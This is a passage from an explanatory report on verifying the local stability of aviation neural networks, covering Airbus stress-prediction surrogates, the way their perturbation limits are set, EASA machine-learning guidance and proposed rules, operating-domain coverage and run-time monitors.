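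### Airbus's stress predictions

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed results for a second maintenance application. It tests Airbus networks that predict stress in an aircraft's structure from the loads on it. These networks are surrogates, or fast substitutes for slow engineering simulations. Airlines currently assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had similar flights and maintain them for the worst case. Fast stress predictions could let airlines tailor maintenance to each aircraft.

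The networks have 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units and 81 outputs. Each input may change by up to 5% of its own value. The permitted change in an output depends on its size:

- if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, output i may change by up to 1;
- if |fᵢ(x)| > 10, output i may change by up to 5% of |fᵢ(x)|.

A test point passes only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits. Ducoffe and colleagues took the requirements from Airbus's structure experts, so these numbers have a stated origin, unlike those in the bearing benchmark. But they set the input figure equal to the output figure instead of deriving it from the accuracy of the loads.

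They tested the points in three stages. They first ran an attack to search for counterexamples, then used line bounds to try to prove the remaining points stable, and finally used mixed-integer programming to settle the rest. The table shows the results for two networks that differ in the number of training epochs, or passes through the training data.

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample from the attack | 442 | 448 |
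| Proved with line bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved with mixed-integer programming | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 17 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time with mixed-integer programming alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

Verification gave a definite answer for all 1,000 points, which is rare among the cases so far. Its speed also shows that scale is no obstacle for networks of this kind. But the share of stable points is of little use for judging how good the predictions are, because a network that has barely begun training passes as often as one trained for 500 epochs.

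### Would a perfect network pass?

The property may also be too strict for some correct predictions. In many structures, stress is close to a weighted sum of the loads. Suppose two loads contribute 60 and −40 to the stress at one point, for a total of 20. The property allows this output to change by 5% of 20, or 1. But if the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the contributions become 63 and −38 and the true stress becomes 25, so a perfect surrogate would violate the property.

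For such a sum, the worst-case change is 5% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. This equals 5% of the stress only if all contributions have the same sign. Whenever loads partly cancel, a correct network has to exceed the limit, unless the stress is small enough for the fixed limit of 1 to apply.

This could explain some of the 44% to 45% of points that failed. Ducoffe and colleagues found most counterexamples among outputs above 10, where the percentage limit applies. Oddly, the allowed change also drops at 10, so an output of 9.9 may change by 1 but an output of 10.1 by only about 0.5. The researchers suggest looking into looser limits, but they also want to train the networks to be more stable, which would make the prediction worse in the example.

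A better property for a surrogate would compare the network with the simulation at the same altered input. If the simulation is a weighted sum, a verifier can include it as a linear layer and bound the difference. An analyst could then treat uncertainty in the loads separately, using the cholesterol calculation from the section on blood tests.

### Is a percentage the right error?

Few instruments have an error that is only a percentage of the reading. Many also have a fixed error caused by an offset or electronic noise. For example, a load sensor with a range of 100 units might be wrong by up to 0.5 units plus 1% of the reading.

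| Load | Change allowed by the 5% rule | Largest sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 12.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The 5% box is too narrow for small loads, and at a load of zero it allows no error. For the largest loads, it is more than three times too wide. A proof that uses this box can therefore miss real errors in one input and fail because of errors that cannot occur in another.

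The Airbus networks use normalized loads, which can make this worse. Normalizing often means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. An average load then becomes zero, so a percentage-based rule would allow for no measurement error, even though the load may be large in physical units. If normalizing only means dividing by a constant, a percentage of the normalized load is the same percentage of the physical load.

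Percentages do suit one common fault. If a sensor's sensitivity is 3% too high, every reading is 3% too high. But this error is shared across readings, like a bias in the fuel sensor. In the two-load example, raising both loads by 5% changes the stress from 20 to 21, which is just within the limit. So the same property can hold for a shared calibration error and fail for independent ones.

The remedy for both maintenance networks is an uncertainty budget, which laboratories already use. It would list a fixed and a proportional error for each input, along with any errors that inputs share. For the bearing, someone would have to trace the raw sensor errors through the calculation of each indicator, because a 1% error in a signal can become a 2% error in an indicator based on the signal's square.

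### What European guidance requires

The main European guidance is Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, which is not yet law. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives for companies seeking approval, and lists possible ways to meet each objective. The paper uses "stability" for behaviour under ordinary fluctuations and "robustness" for behaviour in adverse conditions.

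| Objectives | What the applicant should do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the operational design domain | Which standards should guide the choice |
| DA-04 | State the required accuracy and resolution of the data | Whether a proof has to use these figures |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Verify stability under expected changes such as sensor noise | How large the changes should be |
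| LM-13, IMP-10 | Verify robustness in conditions such as snow and fog | How severe the conditions should be |
| DM-08, LM-16 | Confirm that tests cover the operational design domain | How finely they should cover it |

None of these objectives specifies who must justify the size of the perturbation. The closest wording is in the guidance for LM-12, which refers to "anticipated perturbations in the operational phase". Every objective is addressed to the applicant, so the applicant presumably has to anticipate them. But an applicant could choose a perturbation of 1%, prove stability for it and satisfy the wording without showing that the sensor is accurate to within 1%.

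EASA could use DA-04 to close this gap. If an applicant requires an indicator to be accurate to within 2% but proves stability only for changes of up to 1%, a reviewer can see the mismatch. EASA would only have to require that the figures match or that the applicant explain the difference. The sensor's supplier would provide the error limits, and the applicant would remain responsible for using them.

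LM-12 and LM-13 apply to the trained model, and their counterparts, IMP-09 and IMP-10, apply to the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. A proof for the first may not hold for the second, as the rounding errors in the opening section suggest. Another objective, LM-11, is to analyze the training itself, including the effect of its random starting point. Such an analysis could find variation like that among Le and Cao's ten digit classifiers, whose shares of proved images differed widely.

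EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they appear "limited to local evaluations". LM-12, however, requires stability across the whole operational design domain. Proofs at test points alone cannot establish that, so an applicant has to add an argument about the inputs between those points.

International standards also treat proofs and statistics as complementary. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and the draft 24029-3 covers statistical methods. The better choice for LM-12 depends on whether the applicant knows the distribution of the sensor's error or only its limit.

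### Rules in preparation

EASA is developing binding rules for AI in aviation. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026), intending it to answer the requirements of the European Union's AI Act and to form a framework for all of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for each field. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward those field-specific requirements.

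EASA is also revising the Concept Paper. It published a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 and took comments until August 12. The proposal adds techniques such as reinforcement learning. It also covers systems that operate without a person present.

Much of the detail will come from an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint committee of the aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines an early draft. The draft requires developers to show that a trained model has no unintended behaviour by checking how it responds between training points, to small disturbances around those points, and near the edge of the operational design domain. In EASA's vocabulary, by contrast, robustness also includes bad weather well inside the domain, so an applicant who reports "robustness" should say which meaning applies.

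EASA's conference paper includes questions that authorities could put to applicants about the boundaries of the operational domain, the choice of data and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. None of them is about where the tested range of input variation came from. Adding that question would take little effort, and an applicant with a calibration record could answer it in a page.

### Covering the operating conditions

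Covering the operational design domain is a separate task from covering sensor error. A bearing monitor might have to work at air temperatures from −55 °C to 45 °C, at various shaft speeds and in every phase of flight. A proof could cover all sensor error around every test point and still be of little use if all the points came from summer flights.

EASA asks applicants to describe the domain with parameters and ranges. The parameters can include sensor properties, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For example, very warm air does not occur at cruising altitude. The domain can be narrower than the aircraft's full operating conditions, as long as something else takes over outside it.

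For performance, EASA asks that tests cover all pairs of parameters. If the domain has ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are almost 10 million complete combinations but only 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of ranges. Each test covers 45 of these pairs, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a few dozen are enough.

Forty well-mixed tests can miss a fault that appears only at low temperature, high speed and heavy load together, because they would include that combination only about a quarter of the time. Each test also checks only one point within each range, so it doesn't show the effect of sensor noise there. To cover noise, an applicant would need a stability proof, or a set of random disturbances, at each of those points.

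*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) addresses an earlier step, with processes and formal notation for specifying both the aircraft's operating domain and the narrower domain of its machine-learning part. Any claim of coverage needs a precise specification, because nobody can check whether tests cover "normal weather" until someone has defined it as a set of ranges.

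Even then, the parameters are rarely the network's inputs. Two bearings at the same temperature and speed give different indicators if one is more worn. To prove something for a range of temperatures, an engineer needs a model that links temperature to indicators, much as the generated runway pictures linked an aircraft's position to pixels. Cofer similarly proposes measuring coverage for images in scenarios that a program describes and renders, rather than in pixels.

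In a simple system, a developer can avoid the problem by running every possible input. If a network has two inputs and the system rounds each to one of 100 values, there are only 10,000 combinations. Cofer lists both rounding inputs and dense testing as options for such systems. With ten inputs there would be 10²⁰ combinations, so testing them all becomes impractical well before a network reaches the size of the stress network.

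### Monitors for inputs outside the domain

Proofs and test sets can't prevent the aircraft from leaving the domain, so EASA asks applicants to include requirements for monitoring the domain in operation and for detecting inputs unlike the data the model was built for. A proof assumes that inputs stay within the verified ranges, and a monitor lets the system check this. If the monitor rejects every input outside those ranges, the proof only has to hold inside them.

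The simplest monitor compares each reading with a permitted range. It can catch a disconnected sensor that returns an extreme value. It misses the most dangerous bias, such as a sensor that reads 10% too low, which makes a worn bearing look healthier while keeping every reading in range. Comparing two sensors, or comparing each reading with earlier ones from the same sensor, would be more likely to catch this bias.

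Statistical detectors analyze all inputs together and can detect unusual combinations, but false alarms limit their use. Suppose one flight in 10,000 leaves the domain, and a detector catches 90% of these flights but also flags 0.1% of normal ones. Only about one alarm in twelve is real. A false alarm on the ground leads to an unnecessary inspection, but a pilot who has seen many false alarms in flight may ignore a real one.

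Another kind of monitor checks what the network does. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design that detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a safe alternative. Cofer demonstrates it on collision avoidance. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each generate a route, the system predicts where each would lead, and a selector chooses between them. The team also tested it with a deliberately defective network.

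This design needs no proof about the network, which makes it attractive for networks too large to verify. But it relies on correct information about the other aircraft. If the reported position is wrong by 500 metres, the prediction meant to expose a bad route starts from the same wrong position. The bearing monitor has no equivalent backup in flight, but a mechanic can inspect the bearing.

### How much the proofs are worth to a regulator

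EASA and Collins concluded from ForMuLA that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several certification objectives. Airbus engineers used to check stability by random sampling, which cannot rule out a rare bad input when 216 loads vary. The three-stage method can rule out such an input for any test point, in seconds or less on average.

Proofs can also reveal unexpected faults. Cofer reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The network always turned away from another aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction, as intended, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This finding is valuable whether or not anyone has measured the sensor noise, because the aircraft must handle that situation even with perfect readings.

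EASA writes in its summary of ForMuLA that the tools need further development in both scale and applicability. Cofer, who co-wrote the bearing paper, expected in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could meet even the strictest assurance level, but that complex ones such as image networks could not yet do so. Verifiers have improved since, but the runway studies from 2024 and 2026 still had few proofs at realistic levels of noise or camera movement.

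EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, examined robustness, data quality and generalization, and EASA plans to use its findings in the new rules. Better methods will help with scale, but the error limits of a bearing sensor have to come from calibration, comparing sensors on the same machine or inspecting bearings after removal. Inspection is especially useful for a maintenance network because each removed bearing also shows whether the network's estimate was right.
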